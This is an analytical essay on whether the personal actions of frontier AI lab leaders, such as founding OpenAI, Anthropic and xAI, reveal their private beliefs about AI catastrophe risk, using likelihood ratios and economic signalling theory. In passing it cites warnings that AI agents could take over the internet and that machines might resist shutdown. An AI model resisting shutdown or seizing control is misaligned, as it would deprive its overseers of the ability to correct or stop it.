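# What AI leaders' personal actions reveal about their beliefs on AI risk

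## How an action can be evidence of a belief

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of their leaders have said publicly that AI could kill a large part of humanity or permanently take control from humans. Their private beliefs about this risk matter to anyone deciding how to regulate the labs or whether to invest in or work for them, because these leaders see the technology earlier than outsiders do and have more say over how fast it develops. Evidence of those beliefs includes their statements and what they do with their own careers, money, property and power.

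AI leaders' statements about risk seem to conflict with their actions. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A year later, he said that the industry should slow down and that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Anthropic kept building AI. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026) pointed out that, in a single fortnight of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public. A chief executive who warns that AI could end humanity and keeps building it may not believe the warning, or he may believe it but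 think that his involvement improves the odds or that the potential benefits justify the risk.

A person's risk belief is the probability they privately give to an AI catastrophe. It is easy to confuse with the numbers people state, which do not all measure the same thing. Amodei was asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, but his answer was about things going very badly, which could include much less severe outcomes. "Doom" can also mean either terrorists using AI-designed viruses or machines resisting shutdown, and an action that makes sense against one may be useless against the other.

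Here, "leader" means a founder, chief executive, chief scientist or comparably senior person at a frontier lab, and "staff" means everyone else who works there.

### Why statements are weak evidence

A leader who privately thinks the risk is 30% and one who privately thinks it is close to zero can both say "25%" with little consequence to themselves. Even a leader who does not believe the warning may have a reason to give it, because warnings can benefit the labs. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists the motives that cynics attribute to the labs: talk of extinction makes AI sound capable enough to run a customer's business, it draws attention away from plagiarism and water use, and it may frighten a government into restricting the field to a few large, well-connected firms. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues for the first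 motive. Investors do not seem to mind the talk, and *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) called the prospect of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish".

Reassuring the public about AI can also serve a leader's commercial interests, so calm statements are no easier to interpret as evidence of belief than alarmed ones. In August 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, criticised the industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses while failing to explain AI's benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). He may well be right, but he also runs a company that needs customers and public tolerance, at a time when Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported.

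A statement alone can do little to settle what someone believes, as the reaction to a post by Evan Hubinger shows. Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios found that people widely took the post for either a communications blunder or calculated "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Readers could interpret the post to fit their existing views of Anthropic, whether or not they trusted the company.

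Alexander considers the corporate-plot stories plainly false, partly because the leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had AI companies, and in some cases before there was an industry. Those early warnings deserve more weight than current ones because the speakers had nothing to sell. But they are evidence of what the person believed at the time, and a person's view of a danger can change once a fortune depends on the product. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The survey isn't evidence of what a particular executive thinks, but it suggests that belief in a high risk is common enough among people who know the field that nobody should start out assuming a leader is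 pretending to hold it.

### How far an action should move an estimate

Actions are a better guide to a person's beliefs than words because they usually require giving something up, but how much better varies widely. We can measure the strength of the evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the action if the person holds the belief divided by its probability if the person does not.

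Suppose an observer wants to know whether an executive is a "believer", meaning that his risk belief is above some chosen level, say 10%. The observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that he is, which is called the prior. The executive then does something that 60% of believers and 40% of other executives would do, so the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. Among 1,000 executives like this one, 120 of the 200 believers and 320 of the 800 others would act. Believers therefore make up 120 of the 440 who act, so the observer should raise the estimate from 20% to about 27%. This is a small increase, even though most believers would act and most others would not.

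Suppose instead that only 10% of believers would take the action, and 1% of the others. Then 20 of the 200 believers act and 8 of the 800 others do, so 20 of the 28 people who act are believers, and the estimate rises from 20% to about 71%. The likelihood ratio is 10. The strength of the evidence depends only on this ratio, so it doesn't matter that 90% of believers would not act. The arithmetic is quicker in odds. A 20% prior is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 10 gives 10 to 4, or about 71%.

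If an executive does not take the rare action, that tells an observer almost nothing about the executive's beliefs. Of the 972 executives who do not take it, 180 are believers, so the observer should lower the probability that the executive is a believer only from 20% to about 18.5%. Critics' frequent remark that a supposedly frightened executive has not done some drastic thing is therefore a weak argument, unless most frightened people would do it.

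Several actions together can be stronger evidence than one. Two actions with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of 2.25, which would raise the 20% prior to 36%, but only if the actions are independent given whether the person holds the belief. If one personality trait, such as a liking for grand gestures, explains both, the second action adds less evidence than the first, and perhaps none.

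Inferring a belief from an action requires an estimate of how often people without the belief do the same thing. Ideally the estimate comes from a comparison group of similar people who don't hold the belief. Researchers have found such groups for executives in other industries, but there are few candidates for the heads of AI labs, and the estimates are mostly judgement. When two observers disagree about what an action shows, they are very often disagreeing about how many billionaires who aren't worried about AI risk would have done the same.

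### The lowest belief that would justify an action

It is possible to say more about a single action by asking what would make it worth doing. Let p be the person's risk belief and L the loss from a catastrophe, as that person values it. Let e be effectiveness, the share of the loss that the person thinks the action would avert. Let b be the side benefit, which covers anything else the action brings, such as money, status, power or comfort, and let c be the cost. A person who weighs these up will act when

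p × L × e + b > c

and rearranging gives

p > (c − b) / (L × e).

The right-hand side is the belief threshold, the lowest value of the risk belief p at which the action is worth taking. The action shows only that p is above this threshold, not how far above it.

Suppose an action costs $2 million, would avert a loss the person values at $5 million if the catastrophe came (L × e), and brings $0.5 million in side benefits. The threshold is (2 − 0.5) / 5, or 30%, and someone who pays for the action presumably thinks a catastrophe is at least that likely. If the side benefits were $2 million instead, the threshold would fall to zero. The action would then pay for itself, so anyone with even the slightest worry would take it. The person may still be deeply afraid, but the action would no longer be evidence of that.

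Because L × e is in the denominator, the threshold is also sensitive to quantities that outsiders can't observe. With the original side benefit, someone who thinks the action is half as effective would need to put the risk at 60% to take it, while someone who values the averted loss at $50 million would need only 3%. If L × e is just $1 million, the threshold is 150%, so even a person certain of catastrophe would keep the money. A leader who takes no precautions may therefore think there is no danger, or that no precaution would work.

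This crude model treats the side benefit and the cost as certain and measures everything in dollars. Because $2 million is a serious sacrifice for one person and trivial for another, c has to be the cost as the person feels it. The model also assumes that the action reduces the danger. If the action increases the danger, e is negative and the inequality reverses, so taking the action implies an upper limit on the person's risk belief. The popular argument that nobody who believed the warnings would build AI has this form.

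The threshold also explains where the figures in a likelihood ratio come from. If everyone had the same costs and benefits, the action would perfectly separate people above 30% from people below it. In reality, side benefits vary. The unworried people who act anyway are mainly those for whom b alone is at least as large as c. The more of them there are, the closer the ratio falls to 1.

### One choice, many beliefs

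Economists have argued about a difficulty underlying these since the 1930s, under the heading of revealed preference, the idea that people's choices reveal what they want, so a researcher need not ask them. Paul Samuelson started the programme in 1938. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), he wanted to rid economics of "utility", which economists widely thought unmeasurable, and to build on observable choices alone. He showed that, with a few basic assumptions, an observer can use what a shopper buys at various prices and incomes to work out limits on what the same shopper would buy at others.

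Inferring preferences from choices alone works for a shopper who knows what is in the basket. It works less well when people don't know how things will turn out, because their choices then depend on what they expect as well as what they want. Beck repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict her future choices badly. Hausman (2023) makes the general point in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that without information about a person's beliefs, we can't infer their preferences from their choices or predict their choices from their preferences.

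Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit more than one explanation and more data of the same kind will not choose between them. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives it an exact form with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum, say $100, and the other accepts or rejects; after a rejection neither gets anything. Proposers in experiments often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign of fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer. Three care only about their own money and three care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each trio, the players hold three different expectations about how likely the other side is to accept a given offer. Working out the best offer for each type gives this:

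| What the proposer expects | Cares only about own payoff | Cares about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $25 | $50 |
| Acceptance rises from zero to 100% for half | $50 | $50 |
| Acceptance rises from zero to 100% only for the whole sum | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer $50, two of them selfish and two fair. If the types are equally common, an even offer has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence of fairness, so the experimenters learn nothing from it about whether the person who made it is fair.

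Manski's experimenters wanted to infer people's values from their choices, but those choices also depended on beliefs. An observer of AI leaders has the opposite and equally serious problem of inferring beliefs from actions that also depend on values. In the threshold formula, the probability p and the loss L appear only as a product. A person who gives a 50% chance to a loss he values at $10 million will therefore act the same as one who gives a 5% chance to a loss he values at $100 million, and their actions in this situation cannot show which probability either of them believes.

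AI leaders seem to differ greatly in their values. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%. Axios reported that in July 2025 he also said he had somewhat reconciled himself to a bad outcome and would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Someone with that attitude might build AI even if they believed the risk was high enough to stop most people. Altman has argued that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. His remark doesn't show that he would accept a risk of extinction, but a person who expects enormous benefits can accept a larger risk than one who does not. A leader who builds AI may therefore have ordinary values and believe the risk is low, or have unusual values and believe it is high.

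Even the word "values" covers several things. In "Rational Fools" (1977, quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006), Amartya Sen complained that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what ought to be done and his actual choices. A leader might give up money out of duty, expecting no personal gain, or stay in a job he thinks he ought to leave. Sen later argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking outside the choices, to the person's objectives, values or norms. Whether it is inconsistent for leaders to warn about a technology while building it, as the charge of hypocrisy implies, therefore depends on what they are trying to achieve, which is itself in dispute.

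One defence of revealed preference does not help an observer who wants to know what someone believes, because it covers only preferences. Some economists and philosophers still argue that a preference is simply a pattern in someone's choices, so there is no hidden state of mind to get wrong. Beck argues that this defence fails even within economics.

Researchers had usually got around the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds this implausible in general, and the assumption is no use for AI catastrophe, where nobody knows the correct probability. He recommends that economists ask people for their subjective probabilities and combine the answers with data on what they do. Surveys have asked for such probabilities since the early 1990s, for things like job loss, crime and future income. The head of an AI lab has far more to gain or lose from his answer than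 a worker has from a survey answer about losing his job, so the lab head's answer is harder to trust. But it can still be compared with his actions. If a leader says 25% and then does something that seems to make sense only above 30%, either the stated number is too low or the observer has misjudged what the action was worth to him, and both possibilities can be checked.

### When a cost carries information

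Economists' standard account of how an action can inform other people when words cannot comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). It considers employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is. All applicants can claim to be good, but they can also acquire education. Employers can learn about productivity from education only if it is easier for more productive applicants to acquire, counting money, time and effort. If it is equally hard for everyone, applicants facing the same wages will all make the same decision, and the employer cannot tell them apart.

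His numerical example has two groups. The first produces 1 unit of value for the employer and the second produces 2. An amount of education y costs members of the first group y and members of the second y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. If that level is 1.5, a member of the first group who got the education would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and does better to skip it and take 1. A member of the second group ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and does better to get it. Only the second group therefore gets the education, and the same is true at any level between 1 and 2. Everyone would get it if the level were below 1, and nobody would if it were above 2.

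A costly signal of risk belief works the same way. It is an action that someone without the belief would not find worthwhile. The believer and the unbeliever may give up the same amount, but the believer also expects protection worth p × L × e, the only term in the threshold formula that depends on risk belief. An action distinguishes believers from unbelievers when this term is large compared with the differences between people in side benefits and sacrifices. A large sacrifice alone therefore proves little, because one that also brings fame will attract people who want fame. Spence notes in passing that education may be enjoyable or confer status, and that these returns should be counted along with the wage.

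Spence's model fits AI leaders less well in two respects. First, his job applicants are numerous and seldom in the market, so they have no reputation for honesty to protect. AI leaders are few and famous, and they speak constantly. In principle this should make their words more credible, since being caught in a lie would damage their reputations, but in practice it is hard to show that someone lied about a 25% chance of something that has not happened. Second, Spence's applicants need not think of themselves as signalling, because they only have to do what benefits them. A leader who acts in public may choose the action partly for how it will look. He has less to gain in image from an action he takes privately, so if it comes out later by accident, it will usually be better evidence than the same action announced in a press release.

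### What staff can tell about leaders

Much of the most striking behaviour at the labs has come from staff. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that by June 2025 at least 10 people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology's power. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the labs of "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger publicly backed him.

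The people who took these actions know the technology well, and the actions are decent evidence of what they believe. The actions are only indirect evidence of what the leaders believe, partly because staff and leaders may interpret the same test results differently. A researcher who resigns also gives up only a salary and perhaps some shares, while a founder gives up control of the company and, with it, whatever influence he thinks he has over the outcome. That influence enters the formula as effectiveness, so a founder and a researcher with identical risk beliefs could reasonably do opposite things.

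News reports also give a biased sample, because worried people who resign with a public statement make the news, while those who stay or leave quietly for better pay mostly do not. A count of 10 public resignations means little without the total number of departures and the number of worried people who stayed.

Staff behaviour can still be indirect evidence of a leader's belief. If many well-informed employees act as though the danger is real, the information inside the lab is probably alarming, and the leader has access to it too. Hubinger's statement that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans is slightly more direct evidence, if "we" includes the people he works for. But it is a statement rather than an action, and his employer was about to sell shares when he made it.

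## Founding a lab: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Between 2015 and 2024, a small circle of people, several of whom had worked together, founded OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Each time, the founders cited the dangers of AI as a reason to build it. Founding a lab takes years of work and sometimes means leaving a good job, so it could be strong evidence that they believed what they said. But it can also make a founder rich, famous and powerful, and people who don't particularly fear AI regularly start AI companies.

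### OpenAI, 2015

In February 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator and had no AI lab, published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". On 25 May he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". In June Altman sent a fuller plan that made safety "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed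 to all of it.

These messages, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, are better evidence than the blog post because the two men were not writing for the public. But Altman was writing for Musk, who already feared AI. *Superintelligence FAQ* reports that Musk had called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million to study the danger. Altman wanted Musk's support and told him that even a public endorsement would help with recruiting, so he had a reason to write about safety whatever he privately thought.

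In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that an insult from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had led to its founding (Fortune, 2026). He said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived and called him a "speciesist". Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on "an open-source nonprofit", according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). The story suited his lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. His private email to Greg Brockman, another co-founder, in February 2016 is harder to discount. He wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His fear seems real,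 but it is largely about who would control AI, and someone could feel it strongly while thinking AI is unlikely to kill everyone.

The founders made unequal sacrifices. Musk told the others to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He eventually put in $38 million, according to his testimony as reported in *Musk Testifies Altman 'Looting' OpenAI Charity For Own Gain* (Atkins, 2026). That was less than 0.4% of his fortune, which was already above $10 billion. Altman kept his job at Y Combinator. The researchers gave up more, at least in proportion. OpenAI first offered them $175,000 a year plus a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups, while Facebook's lab had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million.

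OpenAI could not match such pay, so its mission was useful for recruiting. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote to Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement, which described a nonprofit free of the need to generate a financial return. When Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, he reported that the team felt great because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. He also proposed raising each team member's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. A founder who did not fear AI might have chosen the same mission to compete with Google's salaries.

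### Anthropic, 2021

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to several former employees, the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflict between Amodei and Altman also played a part.

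Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, also found mixed motives. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*, she found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, but also slights, power struggles and bad feeling between Amodei and Brockman. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* reduced the dispute to how fast to move and who should be in charge. The motives would be hard to separate even with complete records, because someone who thinks reckless people are running a dangerous project will want to run it himself, as will someone who is merely ambitious.

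The best evidence that Amodei's concern about safety was sincere is an email he wrote in December 2017, three years before the split. OpenAI was short of money, and Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, had come up with a plan to auction rights to its future artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work) to governments, including those of rival powers. Amodei told them that the plan would worsen an arms race and might lead to atrocities. The journalist Kevin Roose reported this in *The Atlantic* after more than 150 interviews, and *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, by 龙, summarises his account. OpenAI told Roose that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country. Amodei's email was private, it opposed a source of money for his own employer, and he had no rival company to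 promote. However, it concerns states misusing AI more than AI escaping control.

Amodei gave up a senior post at a leading lab and gained a lab that he controlled. By late November 2026 the stock market valued Anthropic at about $1 trillion, and the founders have pledged to give most of their wealth away. The side benefit in his decision should be judged by what he expected in 2021, when Anthropic had a safety team and no product, rather than by that valuation. Still, he had more reason than most people to expect a large benefit, because in 2017 he had written a 26-page internal paper arguing that machine intelligence is mainly a matter of scale. That argument implied that whoever built the largest models would own something valuable.

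### xAI, 2023, and Safe Superintelligence, 2024

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to OpenAI's (2024) timeline, he started xAI the same month. By 15 May he had emailed Twitter, which he owned, to say that its purchases of AI chips were "necessary" and that xAI should pay for them. Internal Tech Emails published the email, which came out in a separate lawsuit, in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

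Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, noted that none of the executives who signed the letter kept to it, and suggested that the pause had another purpose. Taken literally, the charge does not quite fit Musk, because the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and his two-month-old company had no such system in training. But a late entrant gains the most from a pause that holds back the leaders, so signing would have made sense whether he feared AI or wanted a commercial advantage.

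Musk said in April 2023 that he would build a "truth-seeking" AI, which he thought would be unlikely to wipe out humans because it would find them interesting. He also had a grievance against OpenAI, which he had left after its other founders refused his demand for control in 2017. xAI also brought him a large financial benefit. When he merged it with his social network X in March 2025, he valued xAI at $80 billion, The Information reported. His rocket company, SpaceX, later bought xAI.

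At the 2026 trial, Musk testified that AI would end up "killing us all" unless it stayed out of reach of people who want to profit from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Taken literally, his argument applies to his own company, so it is more likely that he exaggerated for the jury or makes an exception for himself.

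Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. They said the company would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure would not rush the work. Forgoing revenue is a real cost, and accepting it fits a founder who fears a race, but also one who expects superintelligence soon and thinks chatbots are a distraction. The company still attracted investment, and press reports in April 2025 put its value at $32 billion.

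### The argument that a believer would not build

Many people who hear these founders' warnings ask, in Axios's words, "Then why are you racing to build it?" *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) illustrates the concern with a taxi driver who proposes to jump a bridge that is starting to open, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing you and your family. Anyone sane would decline, yet the founder of an AI lab appears to accept a worse gamble on behalf of eight billion people without asking them.

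Häggström uses the comparison to argue that building is wrong. Used instead as an argument about what founders believe, it needs four premises:

1. The founder thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will kill everyone.
2. The founder thinks that starting another lab increases that chance.
3. The founder does not think that the expected benefits are worth the increase.
4. People do not do things that they think are this harmful.

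If all four premises were true of someone, that person would not found a lab. At least one must therefore be false of every founder, but founding a lab doesn't show which. Critics usually conclude that the first is false. That follows only if the other three are true, and founders openly reject the second and third.

The fourth is also doubtful. Häggström thinks short-term market incentives are part of the explanation, and people sometimes act against their own judgement when the rewards are immediate. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian MPs that the motives in the industry include "the desire to make tons of money", according to openparliament.ca. He added that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and regard this as the next step in evolution. Someone who wants this could put the chance of extinction at 90% and still build AI enthusiastically, because he would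 hardly consider extinction a loss.

### Whether another lab adds to the danger

Altman's May 2015 email is an early example of the argument that someone else will build AI anyway. He made the point more generally in 2019, in a remark Häggström quotes: "technology happens because it is possible". If that is right, the danger is the same whether or not a particular founder starts a lab, so starting one does no harm.

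The reply that another team would have done it anyway would be convincing from a minor participant, but it is less convincing from people who can change the pace of the field. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. Amodei had already helped to start that boom by leading work on GPT-3. There is also some tension between telling investors that no other team can do what yours can and telling critics that any other team would have done it.

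Even if the reply is true of each lab, it can fail for all of them together. Häggström compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Krueger thinks the leaders are scared and would like something to defuse the race, but wrongly assume that nothing can. In his view, governments could slow the race by controlling the computer chips it needs. If he is right, the founders are mistaken about politics, but their fear of AI may be genuine.

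A bolder reply is that a careful builder makes AI safer. Anthropic told Nolan that it wants a "race to the top", in which it proves that a cautious company can succeed commercially and so pushes competitors to compete on safety. OpenAI's founders wanted to make AI safer by giving it to many people, so that no single owner or system could dominate.

Six days after OpenAI's launch, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared the lab's approach to breaking a nuclear monopoly by sending every household instructions for a bomb. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the released emails sent the essay to Musk and warned that OpenAI's approach "may increase the risk to the world". Sutskever answered that openness would be dangerous if AI improved very suddenly and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer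 to building AI, although sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The exchange reflects badly on the founders' public talk of openness, but it also shows that they privately treated runaway AI as something to plan for, when they could have ignored the warning.

The record since then should make outsiders doubt the careful-builder theory. Häggström writes that DeepMind's founders created it to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI came partly from distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI came from distrust of OpenAI. Each new group thought it would be the responsible one, and each added a competitor. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. That is an opinion about Anthropic's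 effect, though, and Anthropic's founders can sincerely hold the opposite one. Nobody can establish who is right, because nobody knows how the past five years would have gone without Anthropic.

### Whether the benefits are worth it

A founder can also accept that another lab adds some risk and think the risk worth taking. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström reports that Aaronson's own is 2%. His reason is that other things also threaten to destroy humanity, and AI might save us from them.

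Häggström doesn't say exactly how much risk he would accept, but puts it well below the present risk, which he thinks is in double digits. He also warns against allowing the same risk for each new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly under half.

Amodei's 25% is for AI as a whole, whoever builds it, so comparing it with Aaronson's 2% does not show that Amodei either has an enormous appetite for risk or does not mean what he says. He has to justify only the part that Anthropic adds. If he thinks the chance would be 24% without Anthropic, he is accepting one percentage point of added risk, and if he thinks it would be 27%, he is accepting none.

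### How much founding a lab says about belief

If a founder thinks that his lab adds to the danger, the threshold formula sets an upper limit on his risk belief. He will act only if

p < (b − c) / (L × |e|),

where |e| is the size of the harm as a share of the loss. Suppose the founder's side benefit, less his costs, is worth 1% of what he would lose in a catastrophe. If he thinks that his lab makes a catastrophe a tenth more likely, say 22% instead of 20%, he will found it only if his risk belief is below 10%. If he thinks that it adds a hundredth, the limit rises to 100%, so he could be certain of disaster and still go ahead. If he thinks that the lab reduces the danger, there is no limit at all.

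The argument from hypocrisy is strongest against an altruist. Someone who values humanity's survival a million times more than his own net benefit, and thinks his lab would raise the risk by a hundredth of its existing level, would have to put that risk below 0.01% to justify starting the lab. These founders all say they care about humanity, but they also say their labs help. If they believe that, caring more about humanity gives them more reason to build.

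Believing that AI risk is high therefore gives people who trust themselves to be careful a reason to found a lab, and people who expect to make things worse a reason to stay away. Many people don't hold this belief and decide on the usual grounds of money, interest and ambition. Researchers from Google, DeepMind and Meta founded Cohere in 2019, Character.AI in 2021 and Mistral in 2023, and none of these companies gave preventing extinction as its purpose.

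Suppose 5% of worried researchers with the right skills and contacts would found a lab, and 4% of unworried ones would. Both figures are guesses, but a wide gap between them would be hard to defend. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, which raises a 20% prior that a founder is worried to about 24%. The ratio for Anthropic is probably nearer 2, because Amodei had objected in private years earlier and began with a safety team instead of a product. That would raise the same prior to 33%. The ratio for xAI is about 1, since Musk had a grievance, a fortune to invest and a history of founding companies in any field that interested him.

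### The marketing explanation

The founders' warnings may themselves be a sales technique, as Kayser-Bril argues by comparing AI companies with tobacco companies. When scientists linked smoking to disease, cigarette companies asked for more research, and most industries have since copied them. AI companies instead advertised a danger larger than any their critics had alleged. In early 2023, European politicians were drafting the AI Act, which targeted harms such as discrimination and deepfakes and threatened the companies' profits. Talk of extinction made those harms look minor and implied that only the companies could control their creations. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction warning and praising the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

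Other critics say the warnings help sell AI, and *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) called the executives' alarm "perversely excellent marketing". Anthropic has an extra reason to warn, because general fear of AI favours the lab with the safest reputation. Amodei has likened his competitors to tobacco companies, and people inside Anthropic say its brand strategy is to present itself as the "healthy alternative", according to To Vima.

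The most defensible version of this explanation is that founders benefit from giving warnings and would give them whether or not they believed them, so listeners should ignore the warnings. This version does not imply that anyone is lying.

Krueger made the same objection as Alexander, telling the MPs that the idea of a corporate stunt is "demonstrably false" because people in the field had these concerns decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This history shows where the idea came from, but a founder's own early record is better evidence of whether he believes it. Altman's blog post came out ten months before OpenAI's launch. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) reports that in June 2015 he told an audience that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. He added that if he were President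 Obama, he would spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety research, and that he had just invested in a company that did some. Musk testified that he met Obama in 2015 to explain his fears about AI.

Altman's early statements are weaker evidence of his beliefs than they look, because he may have been building support for a lab. He emailed Musk only three months after the blog post, and by the time of his June remarks the two were already discussing a lab. His June plan even included a letter on regulation, which he proposed to hold back until the lab was under way and then release with a message about the constraints the world needed. But if he had only wanted a successful AI company in 2015, there were easier ways to promote one than to say its product might end the world, which investors were not used to hearing then.

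Other executives' statements also count against the marketing explanation. If talk of extinction helped sell AI, everyone who sells AI should use it. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was spending heavily on AI, called Musk's fears "hysterical", according to a message in *OpenAI Email Archives*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI and has profited enormously from the boom, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. A defender could fairly answer that established companies have existing businesses to protect from regulators, while a new lab has to persuade investors that it is building something momentous. But that limits the marketing explanation to start-ups, and it doesn't account for Mistral and Cohere, which raised money without talking about extinction.

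Marketing poorly explains why the founders first became worried about AI risk, but it better explains how loudly they voice that worry, to whom and when.

### When the stake shapes the belief

All this assumes that founders' beliefs led to their actions, but owning part of a lab can also influence what founders believe, because it gives them a reason to believe whatever makes owning it acceptable. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would satisfy a neutral observer, but that the wish affects which evidence they look for and how hard they question it. In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, but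 only when the article described the danger as serious. Men showed no such difference.

Assigning people an interest at random can have the same effect. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the evidence from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and had them negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. Each person also guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 more than defendants did, although both had read the same documents. When people learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. An interest apparently biases people mainly while they are first making sense of the evidence. This is another reason to prefer what founders wrote before they had labs.

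Founders have far more at stake than the few dollars or coffee habit in those experiments, and two of OpenAI's founders noticed motivated reasoning in themselves. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman were negotiating with Musk and Altman over a new for-profit company. In a message published by Internal Tech Emails, they wrote that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They had not pressed the question of who would control AGI because they thought their equity was good enough. They compared this to AI experts who dismiss safety because they do not really believe that they will succeed in building AGI. Such admissions are rare, partly because motivated reasoning is hard to notice in oneself.

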